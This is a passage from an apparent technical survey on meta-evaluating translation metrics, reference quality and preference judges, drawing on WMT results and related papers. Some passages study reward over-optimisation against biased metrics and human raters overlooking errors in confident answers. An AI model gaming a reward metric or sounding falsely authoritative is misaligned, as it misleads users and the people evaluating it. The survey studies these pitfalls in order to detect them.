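Ties are rare between system averages but common between single translations. Two translations without a marked error may get the same human score, while a learned metric gives them 0.841 and 0.840. If the evaluator counts this as a disagreement, it unfairly penalizes metrics that score to many decimal places.

Deutsch and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by tie calibration. The evaluator picks a threshold *ε*, treats metric scores no further apart than *ε* as tied, and calculates

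$$\text{acc}_{\text{eq}} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} + \text{pairs tied in both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The evaluator chooses the *ε* that maximizes this accuracy. If people score three translations 95, 95 and 60 and the metric gives them 0.84, 0.83 and 0.70, the accuracy is 2/3 without calibration and 1 with *ε* at 0.02. Calibration only adds ties between nearly equal scores, so it cannot separate translations that the metric scored equally.

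Researchers can use sentinel metrics to test whether such statistics work. These are learned metrics deliberately denied information they need. One receives only the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. Another receives only the output, so it can score how well the text reads but not whether its meaning is correct. If a sentinel ranks high, something is wrong with the test data or the statistic. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared 26 metrics on the English–German data from WMT 2024, using several statistics.

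| Metric | Pooled Pearson | Calibrated accuracy | Pairwise Difference Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.459 | 0.530 | 0.443 |
| COMET-22 | 0.311 | 0.482 | 0.322 |
| BLEU | 0.149 | 0.431 | 0.151 |
| Sentinel that sees only the output | 0.306 | 0.517 | 0.223 |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | 0.262 | 0.429 | 0.000 |

The first column is one correlation over all translations of all segments. The source-only sentinel beats BLEU in this column, even though it uses none of the translations, because pooling segments rewards a metric for predicting which sentences are hard.

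Calibrated accuracy avoids this by comparing only translations of the same segment. The source-only sentinel still reaches 0.429, because it scores every pair as a tie and the annotators tied about 43% of the pairs. BLEU's 0.431 is therefore barely better than calling every pair a tie. The output-only sentinel ranks sixth of the 26 metrics, ahead of COMET-22.

DiIanni and Deutsch propose the statistic in the last column, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). For every pair of translations of the same segment, the evaluator takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores, then calculates one Pearson correlation over the pairs from all segments. Large human differences count for more than small ones, and subtracting scores within a segment removes the effect of its difficulty. Under PDP, the output-only sentinel falls to sixteenth place.

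PDP also did better in a test that treated a second and a third round of human ratings as metrics. On the 2023 English–German data, PDP ranked these two rounds first and second, while calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. If people judge translation better than metrics do, PDP's result is more believable. But PDP is a Pearson correlation, so it is still sensitive to extreme outliers, the fault that Mathur and colleagues had criticised.

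A further test used artificial metrics that each detected one category of error perfectly. Their calibrated accuracy depended more on the number of errors in the category, while their PDP score depended more on how heavily annotators penalised each error. A model that often rephrases without changing the meaning may produce many small differences and few serious ones, so the choice of statistic could decide which metric looks best for judging it.

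### Whether to drop BLEU

The organisers of the 2022 metrics task urged researchers to stop using BLEU, and Shayegh and colleagues cite their results as evidence that lexical metrics cannot measure the quality of modern systems. The 2024 English–German figures above support this view, since BLEU is far behind XCOMET on every statistic. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) adds further evidence by citing a review of language models' literary translations, in which overlap metrics broadly agreed with readers or experts in only one of seven studies.

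At WMT 2025, language models gave the best system rankings, but the three best metrics at the segment level were chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare the output with the reference word by word, using a neural model's word vectors. The table shows these results beside those of 2026. The 2025 figures are averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

| Metric | 2025, systems (SPA) | 2025, segments (calibrated accuracy) | 2026, systems (SPA) | 2026, segments (PDP) |
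|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model* | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

*GPT-4.1 in 2025 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026, both without a reference.

Lavie and colleagues call the 2025 segment-level result surprising and offer possible reasons. The organisers had picked hard source texts, the segments were paragraphs instead of sentences, and the languages and translation quality varied more than before.

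The handling of ties may be another reason. All twelve general-purpose language models scored below the output-only sentinel, which reached 0.494, and it is hard to believe that GPT-4.1 judges translations worse than a metric that doesn't use the source. The source-only sentinel scored 0.193, so annotators tied only about a fifth of the pairs, far fewer than in the 2024 English–German data. A language model that gives round scores ties many translations that people told apart, and calibration can't break those ties. Lavie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

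Their results contain good evidence that references help. One team entered the same reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, with and without access to the reference. Access raised segment-level accuracy from 0.499 to 0.549 and SPA from 0.833 to 0.846. The quality of the reference also matters. The organisers found that when annotators ranked the reference in the middle of the field, SPA was about 0.15 lower for BLEU and chrF than in language pairs where the reference ranked alone at the top, but only 0.03 lower for GPT-4.1.

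The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the WMT 2026 findings with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", so their main result is that small models with public weights can compete as judges of translation. The last two columns of the table come from *Hy-MT3*, which reprints scores from the findings for eight translation directions. Prompted language models led at both the system and segment levels. The best official entry was Gemini 3.6 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Sol close behind. chrF was still ahead of COMET-22 in ranking systems and slightly behind it on segments.

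The two years are not directly comparable. WMT (2026) explains that the 2026 references were machine translations that people corrected or software selected, whereas in 2025 professionals translated from scratch. Annotators also saw three outputs side by side. The segment-level statistic and most of the language pairs changed too, so the recovery of the language models may be partly due to PDP as well as to better models.

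The results since 2022 give little reason to choose BLEU over a strong language model as the main measure of quality. But they also count against the idea that every learned metric is an improvement. CometKiwi, the QE metric behind much of the evidence on preference-trained translators, did worse than chrF in both years and at both levels. If BLEU falls while CometKiwi rises, these rankings alone are no reason to trust CometKiwi over BLEU.

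### How large a difference must be

A score gap can be too large to be sampling noise and still too small for people to notice. Lavie and colleagues estimated both thresholds for each metric. To estimate the gap people notice, they first ran a t-test on the human scores of every pair of systems. They then used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, to predict the probability of a significant difference in human scores from the metric gap. That probability reached 80% at a gap of 3.0 BLEU, 2.8 chrF or 0.017 COMET-22. A gap of only 0.87 BLEU had an 80% chance of being a statistically significant difference in BLEU scores.

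These limits vary greatly by language pair. In the 2024 contest, the organisers fitted a separate curve for each pair and needed a gap of 5.4 BLEU for English–German, 11 for English–Spanish and 1.4 for Japanese–Chinese. Many researchers had considered a 2-point improvement noticeable. The 2024 estimates are rough. When the organisers fitted the English–Spanish curve without one system and tested it on that system, its precision ranged from 0 to 100%. The figure of 11 is therefore little more than evidence that BLEU gaps were a poor guide for that pair. Pooling 14 language pairs in 2025 gave steadier estimates but hid the differences between pairs.

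In the CPO experiments on ALMA, average BLEU for translation out of English fell by 4.84, which is above the pooled limit but below the English–German limit. COMET-22 rose by a little over half a point on a 100-point scale, where the limit would be 1.7. From Chinese into English, BLEU fell by 2.23, which is below the pooled limit, yet annotators rated the new model higher. So a gap below the limit doesn't show that people would find the two models equally good.

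A gap above the limit isn't conclusive either. The curve describes how BLEU usually relates to human scores among competing systems, where a system with much higher BLEU tends to be better. That relation may not hold for two checkpoints of one model when BLEU and human judgments disagree about them.

### Adequacy and fluency

A translation is adequate if it conveys the meaning of the source, and fluent if it is grammatical and natural. A single human score combines the two. Shayegh and colleagues sorted the errors marked in five WMT datasets into adequacy and fluency errors. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency. A metric that gives a single score can't agree with both rankings of such a pair.

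The combined human score mostly followed adequacy. On average, the adequacy ranking agreed with the combined score on the order of 96% of system pairs, and the fluency ranking agreed on 76%. The combined score is a sum, so it mostly follows whichever part varies more, and the average variance between systems was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. A metric that measures adequacy well will therefore do well at WMT even if it measures fluency poorly.

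Part of this imbalance reflects the annotators' view that a wrong meaning is worse than an awkward phrase. The rest depends on which systems entered the contest. Shayegh and colleagues tried to remove the second part by adding synthetic systems to balance the spread of adequacy and fluency. Shayegh and Kazemi object that the synthetic systems don't resemble real ones. They also argue that an imbalance among the entrants is a bias only if it differs from the imbalance among translation systems in general, which nobody knows.

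They propose that evaluators choose the balance themselves. Give each system *k* a weight *w_k*, let the weights sum to 1, and let *σ_a²(w)* and *σ_f²(w)* be the weighted variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. The balance is

$$\beta(w) = \frac{\sigma_a^2(w)}{\sigma_a^2(w)+\sigma_f^2(w)}$$

Their algorithm finds the most even weights that produce a chosen *β*, and SPA then counts each pair of systems in proportion to the product of their weights. With equal weights, *β* is 0.84 for English–German in 2023 and 0.69 in 2024, based on the variances that Shayegh and colleagues report. A metric could rise or fall in the ranking between those years only because different systems took part.

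The method can't create variety that the data lacks, since the available systems limit which values of *β* it can reach. The evaluator also has to decide which balance is right. A high *β* makes sense for a drug leaflet. When two checkpoints of a strong translation model are almost equally accurate and differ mainly in how their sentences read, a low *β* suits the comparison better. If a metric ranks well only at high *β*, that result doesn't establish that it can be used to compare such checkpoints.

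### Errors that depend on the system

Averaging over more segments removes a metric's random errors, but not an error that affects all of one system's outputs. Suppose a metric's average score for system *s* is its true quality *q_s* plus an error *e_s*. The metric's verdict on two checkpoints is then

$$m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}} = (q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}) + (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

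A larger test set narrows the confidence interval around the difference in metric scores between two checkpoints, but it doesn't remove the part of that difference caused by the metric's bias. If the metric adds two points for a polished style, and preference training makes the style more polished, the new checkpoint gains up to two points without translating any better. A meta-evaluation on ordinary systems won't reveal this bias if their styles are all about equally polished.

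Training on the metric itself makes such errors more likely. Write the reward for one output as *r* = *q* + *e*, and suppose that *q* and *e* are uncorrelated among the outputs for a given source segment. By the covariance formula from the previous section, when the KL penalty begins to weaken, the average reward rises at the rate Var(*r*) and average quality at the rate Cov(*q*, *r*), which here equals Var(*q*). The share of the reward gain that is real improvement is therefore

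$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)} = \mathrm{corr}(q, r)^2$$

DiIanni and Deutsch calculated Pearson correlations within each segment of the 2024 English–German data, and XCOMET's averaged 0.404. Its square is 0.16, so at face value only about a sixth of an initial gain in XCOMET would be real. This estimate is rough at best, because noise in the human scores lowers the correlation and makes the share look too small, and because the translations came from many systems instead of one model. Still, the segment-level correlation is the relevant one here, and it can be low even when a metric's system-level correlation is high.

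Some systems competing at WMT 2025 had used automatic metrics in training, for example as part of the reward. Lavie and colleagues recalculated SPA using only systems that were very unlikely to have done so, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU, chrF and GPT-4.1 each changed by less than 0.01. Systems trained against metrics had thus made the metrics developers commonly train against look worse. Lavie and colleagues warn against evaluating a system with any metric that played a role in its training. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gives a similar warning about systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations.

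CometKiwi's score rose by only 0.025 in the smaller group, to 0.551, so metric-trained systems don't explain its poor result. The smaller group also doesn't show how metrics perform on systems without preference training, because general-purpose language models have usually had such training, though with rewards other than translation metrics.

Some statistics are not very sensitive to a metric's bias toward one system. DiIanni and Deutsch added a constant to all of one system's scores in a set of human scores. PDP changed less than calibrated accuracy did, which they count in PDP's favour because system-level statistics exist to catch such cases. An evaluator who relies on PDP alone could therefore approve a metric that favours one checkpoint. It is safer to have people score outputs from both checkpoints, put the metric and human scores on a common scale, and compare the average metric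 score minus the average human score for each checkpoint. If this difference is larger for the new checkpoint, the metric overstates the improvement by the amount it grew.

### Metrics and reward models

Benchmarks test a reward model much as they test a segment-level metric, by measuring how often it picks the output that people preferred. Gehrmann found that fewer than 10% of the papers cited in research on either reward models or metrics came from the other field, and ran two small experiments to show what the fields lose by working separately.

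The first used the hard translation pairs in a multilingual benchmark for reward models, whose creators had not tested any translation metric. Gehrmann added CometKiwi, a metric with 550 million parameters. It chose the better translation 86% of the time from English into Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, and 68% of the time from English into German, compared with 69% for the best language model. Into English, it scored 59% from either language, while GPT-4o scored 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. An old, small metric can therefore compete with language models on some language pairs, but these results don't show that it is the better judge overall.

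In the second experiment, language models judged whether the source article supported a summary. A metric trained on human ratings of this kind had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, and none of the prompted models exceeded 0.50. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same verdict 89% of the time, whereas human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two models that agree this closely may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

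Ties are also a problem in both fields. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) tested four leading reward models on prompts with several equally good answers and found them oversensitive, meaning that they gave such answers different scores. For all four, grouping nearby scores improved the balance between ignoring meaningless differences and detecting real ones. This is close to tie calibration, but spurious differences matter more in a reward because training can change the model in response to them, whereas in a metric they add noise to an average.

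Gehrmann also says the comparison between metrics and reward models has limits. Metrics usually measure one aspect of quality that researchers can define and share, while a reward model for a chat assistant has to cover many tasks and its developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse. Two developers may rightly want different answers, so a common benchmark for their reward models means less than one for translation metrics.

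The other limit is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An evaluation metric has to rank existing outputs, but a reward model must also give sensible scores to the outputs a model learns to produce because they score highly. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't test this.

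## Checking the references

A reference score can fall because the new checkpoint writes worse or because the references suit the old checkpoint better. To test the second possibility, an evaluator can keep both checkpoints' outputs, change the references and score the outputs again. Any change in the gap between the two checkpoints' scores must then come from the references. The new references can correct mistakes in the originals, add more translations or express the same meaning in different words.

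### Scoring the same outputs again

Suppose a second translator renders the sentence about the medicine as "Her doctor said she should eat before taking the medicine." The BLEU scores then change as follows.

| Output | First reference only | Both references |
|---|---|---|
| "The doctor told her to take the medicine before eating." | 71 | 79 |
| "The doctor told her she should eat before taking the medicine." | 29 | 81 |

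The correct translation goes from 42 points behind to 2 points ahead. Its earlier low score came from the first translator's choice of words. But the other output, which tells the patient to do the opposite, still scores 79. When a gap closes like this, the evaluator can no longer count lower overlap against the new checkpoint, but also can't conclude that the checkpoint has improved, because a correct output and a wrong one can overlap equally with the references.

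If the fall persists with several good references by different translators, one translator's phrasing can't explain it. The new outputs may contain padding or leave things out, or the translators may all have worked in the same literal style. Reading the sentences with the largest drops should help distinguish these causes. The gap can also widen, for example if a corrected reference restores a phrase that the old reference and the new checkpoint both skipped.

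Changing the references changes the scale of the scores, so comparing the size of the gap before and after can be misleading. Extra references raise most BLEU scores, and heavily reworded ones lower them. If new references cut typical scores from 45 to 13, a 5-point gap would shrink to about 1.4 points even if the relative difference stayed the same. A change of sign is therefore better evidence than a smaller gap. To check whether a change of sign could be due to chance, the evaluator can resample the source segments many times and recompute the gap under both sets of references.

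### Mistakes in the references

The 2023 WMT metrics contest included a human reference that was worse than most of the systems it was used to evaluate. In *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023) had professional translators mark errors in the Chinese–English reference, just as they did for the systems' translations. The reference averaged 4.83 penalty points per segment, compared with 2.10 for the best system. It ranked twelfth of sixteen overall and last on product manuals. The organisers checked the annotations and confirmed that the reference contained many errors.

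They concluded that the Chinese–English reference had significantly lowered the metrics' agreement with human judgment. BLEU's system-level correlation with the human scores was 0.917 for English–German, where the reference ranked first, and 0.734 for Chinese–English. COMET's was 0.990 and 0.898. CometKiwi's, which doesn't depend on the reference, was 0.946 and 0.963. The two language pairs differ in other ways too, so these figures alone can't show how much of the difference the reference caused.

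Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, made a more direct comparison on the same data. When they replaced the Chinese–English reference with the best system's output, COMET's pairwise accuracy rose from 0.783 to 0.908. For English–German, the same replacement lowered it from 0.974 to 0.936. Some of the Chinese–English gain could be automatic, because a system scored against its own output gets a very high score, which here put the best system first, where it belonged. Still, the opposite results suggest that a machine translation can be a better reference than a bad human translation, but worse than a good one.

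To find out which reference errors distort scores most, Kim and colleagues kept the translations fixed, put one kind of error at a time into the references, and recorded how the scores changed. When they added or removed a negation, the same translation lost an average of 5.3 chrF points. Swapped names were worse, because none of the five reference-based metrics detected them reliably. XCOMET in 27% of segments, and MetricX in 23%, gave a translation a higher score when the reference named the wrong person or place than when it named the right one. Wrong names in the references also reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems. Such errors also occur naturally, and made up between 2.6% and 14.7% of the errors that annotators found in three sets of WMT references.

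An evaluator with little time should first check the names and negations in the references against the source. The references to correct should be a random sample. Correcting only those for sentences where the new checkpoint lost points biases the result in its favour, because mistakes that raised its score stay in place. The people making the corrections shouldn't see either checkpoint's output, because they may borrow its wording.

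### Translationese

Good translations can score badly against a reference that has no errors. Translators tend to follow the source sentence's word order and choose the most direct equivalents, so their text often reads differently from text originally written in the target language. Linguists call this style translationese. For the German sentence "Vor der Einnahme des Medikaments sollte etwas gegessen werden", a literal translator might write "Before the intake of the medicine, something should be eaten", while a leaflet written in English would more likely read "Eat something before you take this medicine." The two versions share no two-word sequence. If the literal version is the only reference, a model that copies German sentence structure gets a high BLEU score and a model that writes ordinary English gets close to zero.

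*Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this affects developers' choice of system. Linguists had rewritten the German references for English news sentences, under instructions to paraphrase as much as possible. The researchers then rebuilt the winning English–German system from the 2019 WMT contest step by step, scoring each step against the standard and the paraphrased references. They made two final systems, one with the choices that scored best on the standard references and one with the choices that scored best on the paraphrases. They made all choices using the 2018 test set, and the table gives BLEU on the 2019 set.

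| System | Standard references | Paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on cleaned data | 42.3 | 12.6 |
| + back-translation | 39.4 | 13.1 |
| + fine-tuning on news | 41.1 | 13.6 |
| + ensemble of four models | 43.6 | 13.3 |
| Final system tuned on standard references | 45.0 | 13.4 |
| Final system tuned on paraphrases | 39.8 | 13.7 |

Professional linguists preferred the paraphrase-tuned system, even though it scored 5.2 points lower, a gap that would have led most developers to discard it. They rated 1,000 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6 and gave it an average of 4.72, compared with 4.27 for the system tuned on standard references. Other linguists compared the German sentences side by side without seeing the English, and judged the paraphrase-tuned system more fluent 63.8% of the time and the other system 27.2%.

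The two final systems differ in only a few steps. Both used back-translation and fine-tuning, but only the one tuned on standard references combined four models. This raised its standard BLEU and lowered its paraphrased BLEU. The researchers suspect that an ensemble favours the common, average wording that its models share. The systems also reordered their candidate translations differently, so the human ratings don't show how much of the difference came from the ensemble.

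Back-translation is a closer parallel to preference training, because it changes the style that a model learns. Developers take text written in German, translate it into English by machine, and train the model to recover the German original. When the researchers added this step, BLEU fell by 2.9 points against references that translators had put into German and rose by 7.5 points against references that Germans had written. An evaluator can check for the same pattern by taking an existing test set built for the opposite direction and swapping source and reference. If the new checkpoint scores lower only against translated references, translationese is a likely cause. The source sentences in a swapped test set are themselves translations, which makes them easier to translate, so the researchers left those sentences out of the human evaluation.

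This is strong evidence that a large fall in BLEU can accompany better translation. But it comes from one language pair, one kind of text and two systems that predate today's language models and had no preference training. The paraphrased score also had an advantage, because the better system had been tuned on it.

Rewriting the references matters less for learned metrics. Zouhar and colleagues used COMET to score the English–German systems from the 2019 and 2020 contests, first with standard references and then with paraphrased ones. The scores fell sharply with the paraphrases, but the ranking of the systems and its agreement with human judgment barely changed. If COMET has fallen along with BLEU, translationese in the references is a weaker explanation for the drop. However, two checkpoints may differ more in style than these ordinary contest systems did.

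### References that nobody wrote for the purpose

Reference summaries of news articles were often less suitable as references than translations were, because researchers built the main datasets from text already published with the articles. In CNN/DailyMail, the "summaries" are the bullet points published with each story. XSum removes the first sentence of each BBC article and uses it as the summary of the rest, so the reference may contain facts that the remaining text doesn't mention.

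*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared two models trained on such data with one that had probably never been trained to imitate it. BRIO was the best fine-tuned summarizer of the time, and T0 was a general model whose training included several summarization datasets. The third model, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, received only the article and a request to summarize it in a given number of sentences. The study used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022 so that the models would not have seen them in training. Three crowd workers read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed and no definition of a good summary. The table shows how often a majority chose each model as the best, together with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of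 words that a summary shares with its reference.

| Model | Best, CNN | Best, BBC | ROUGE-L, CNN | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 57% | 24.7 | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 20% | 31.4 | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 30% | 28.5 | 35.8 |

Earlier research had suggested that a difference of 5 ROUGE points or more was large enough to trust. BRIO led GPT-3 by about 7 points on CNN and 20 on XSum, yet readers preferred GPT-3. METEOR, BLEU and metrics based on word vectors also put BRIO ahead. Metrics that score a summary against the article alone mostly did too. Goyal and colleagues point out that some of these metrics were trained on the same reference summaries, so dropping the reference at test time doesn't remove its influence.

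T0's training data helps to explain the result. T0 had higher ROUGE scores than GPT-3 on CNN, DailyMail and XSum, all of which it was trained on. On Newsroom, the only dataset it wasn't trained on, GPT-3 scored slightly higher. T0's higher scores evidently came from familiarity with the datasets' style. Similarly, if the supervised fine-tuning data and the test references come from the same source, the checkpoint before preference training can have an advantage over the one after it. That advantage should shrink on a test set from another source.

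Readers judged summaries of 2022 articles, while the metrics scored summaries of 500 older articles from each dataset, so the study doesn't measure a divergence on a single set of outputs. GPT-3 also wrote longer sentences, averaging 23 words on CNN against BRIO's 16, which may have influenced readers. The readers often disagreed with each other, and all three chose GPT-3 as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles. But GPT-3 led the next model by at least 20 percentage points for both news sources, far too large a gap for chance to be a likely explanation.

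### When BLEU has good references

Despite these cases, Chang and colleagues provide the best evidence that counting shared words can still help judge modern models. With five references, BLEU agreed with Chatbot Arena users almost as often as a reward model did. Even a single reference from a strong model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, gave more than 72% agreement.

References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a strong model, reached only 69.5% agreement, probably because they were too long. They averaged 4.5 times the length of the answers they were compared with, whereas Claude's averaged 1.6 times. Across reference models, agreement fell as the difference in length grew, with a correlation of −0.78. Preference training often makes answers longer, so an evaluator should also try references of about the same length as the new outputs.

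BLEU also worked as a training signal. Chang and colleagues selected the 5,000 prompts out of 50,000 on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU, and trained three models on them in several ways. A little under half of the pool's references came from people and the rest from language models. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

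| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

The random-reward control shows that the gains didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. BLEU nearly matched the reward model on both Qwen models and slightly outperformed it on Llama, where SFT did best. In a separate test, the BLEU-trained 7B model scored higher than the reward-model version on an automatic fact-checking metric for two of three question sets and about the same on the third.

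Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from these two 7B models, without knowing which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model answer outright in 47.5% of cases. Agreement between the two annotators was only fair. The test rules out a collapse in quality but is too small to show that the two models are equal.

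A low BLEU score can be informative when the references are accurate, suitably long and written in a style that readers want, even though BLEU only counts matching words. BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics, where two correct answers can look very different. Strong language models use the headings and lists that chat users tend to like, so part of BLEU's agreement with users may come from layout instead of content.

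Adding references has mixed results. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) argues that evaluation with a single reference is unreliable because most inputs have many good outputs. *References Matter* (2025) tested the effect on two summarization datasets. For summaries that predate large language models, more references brought the metrics closer to human judgment. For summaries by large language models, the extra references had no effect or made agreement slightly worse. COMET can't take several references at once, and when Zouhar and colleagues tried three ways of combining its scores, none helped consistently. So if the new checkpoint still scores lower after four references are added, that is weak evidence against it when all five share the same faults.

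### References made by machines

The references for the 2026 WMT evaluation task were machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected. WMT (2026) calls the software-selected translations "pseudo-references" and warns that some language pairs might have no reference.

References made by correcting a machine translation tend to keep much of the original system's wording, which favours that system and similar ones in scoring. This may have happened by accident in 2023, when the organisers suspected that one of the two Hebrew–English references was an edited copy of a competing system's output.

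Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built pseudo-references for 16 language pairs. Seven models, given various prompts, produced up to 26 candidate translations for each of 3,277 documents. Three QE metrics scored the candidates, and a program chose one. An early version of the program chose text in the wrong language for 145 documents. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the metrics gave fluent Russian better scores than correct Kazakh.

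The researchers solved this by ranking candidates with a single metric, MetricX, and subtracting a penalty for the wrong language. Each candidate starts with a score of *z*, the number of standard deviations by which its MetricX score is better than the average for its document. If a language detector identifies the wrong language with confidence *p*, the score becomes *z* − 3*p*. In one translation into Kazakh, the candidate with the best initial score, 0.82, was in Russian. The detector flagged it with a confidence of 1, so its score dropped to −2.18, and a Kazakh candidate with a score of 0.71 won.

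The finished pseudo-references worked well for ranking systems. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation made from scratch, the researchers ranked 30 systems by chrF and compared the result with the human ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translations. The researchers tested only chrF and couldn't include the ten language pairs without any human reference.

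A good overall ranking can still be unfair to individual systems. GPT-5.5, which wrote 23% of the pseudo-references, had the highest chrF against them but ranked only eighth with human judges. Kanojia and colleagues treat this as a sign of circularity. The advantage needn't be large on any one segment to matter. If a related model wrote 23% of the references and a checkpoint gains 10 chrF points on those segments, its average rises by 2.3 points. That is slightly below the gap at which Freitag, Mathur and colleagues estimated an 80% chance of a significant difference in human scores, which was 2.6 to 3.2 points depending on the language pair.

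The choice of metric also affected the references. TranslateGemma had the best average MetricX score of the seven models, but human judges gave the TranslateGemma translations chosen by the program an average of 54 out of 100, compared with about 80 for those from GPT-5.5 and Gemini. A strong competing system scored almost the same on documents whose references came from specialised translation models as on the rest, so the documents were about equally hard. Using these references to compare checkpoints could therefore penalise a checkpoint for avoiding TranslateGemma's mistakes.

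Resemblance between a model's output and the references is a particular concern after preference training. In the CPO experiments, for instance, GPT-4 supplied some of the translations that the model learned to prefer. If an evaluator replaced the human references with translations by a GPT model, the new checkpoint might catch up in metric score just because it had learned to write like GPT. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues, 2023) found that training a metric on human ratings made it less vulnerable to machine-made references, but the study compared only two versions of one metric.

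Kanojia and colleagues published the origin of every pseudo-reference, so evaluators can check for this problem. They can group the segments by the model that wrote the reference and calculate the gap between the checkpoints in each group. If the new checkpoint catches up only where the reference came from a model that also supplied its training data, the likely cause is that its output resembles the reference. A small set of new human translations, made from the source alone, would be a better test. Such translations came first in the human evaluation at WMT 2026. Corrected machine translations came second or eighth, depending on whether the scores were averaged by document or by segment.

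## Checking the preference judge

If a new checkpoint wins 60% of its comparisons with the old one, its answers may be better, or the judge may favor longer answers, a confident tone or neat headings. To find out, an evaluator can hold one of these features fixed and recompute the win rate. If the win rate stays near 60%, the feature doesn't explain the preference. If it drops to about 50%, the preference depends on the feature, and the evaluator still has to decide whether readers need that feature. Human and model judges call for somewhat different tests, because people rarely have time to check every fact, while a model's verdict may depend on the order of the answers or on how closely one resembles its own writing.

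### Confident wording and human judges

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied which errors people overlook. Crowd workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while a separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then used the errors to predict the overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. False statements, and claims that misrepresented the material in the prompt, lowered it much less.

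In a second experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers again marked errors and were told to look facts up online. The researchers annotated a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found an error.

| Tone | False statements, crowd | False statements, researchers | Prompt misrepresented, crowd | Prompt misrepresented, researchers |
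|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Default | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowd found fewer. The unsure answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong, but this can't explain why the crowd found the most errors in them. The researchers annotated only about 60 answers in each style, so the differences they found between styles could partly be chance. The 22-point gap between the two groups on authoritative answers is much less likely to be chance.

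Confident answers also received better overall scores, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Preference training could therefore teach a model to sound sure of itself. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models of similar rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in many other ways.

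In translation, a change of this kind can be as small as turning "may cause drowsiness" into "causes drowsiness". The second version reads well, so only someone who looks at the source will notice the mistake. An evaluator can test for this by drawing a random sample of pairs, listing the claims in both answers, and having someone check each claim against the source without knowing which checkpoint made it. For open questions, the checker needs a reliable outside source. If the new checkpoint wins more often but makes more false claims, the win rate doesn't reflect the loss of accuracy.

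It helps to check claims separately from the answers that contain them. When Hosking and colleagues paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt, crowd workers marked more factual errors in the answer, although its facts were as true as before. Their poor general impression had apparently affected their fact-checking. Raters who looked for specific errors first also gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely, so the influence runs both ways.

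### Length and formatting in human votes

Raters in the same study preferred longer answers until repetition set in. Chatbot Arena has far more data on this. Its leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength *β* and estimates the probability that A beats B as *σ*(*β_A* − *β_B*). Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the difference in length:

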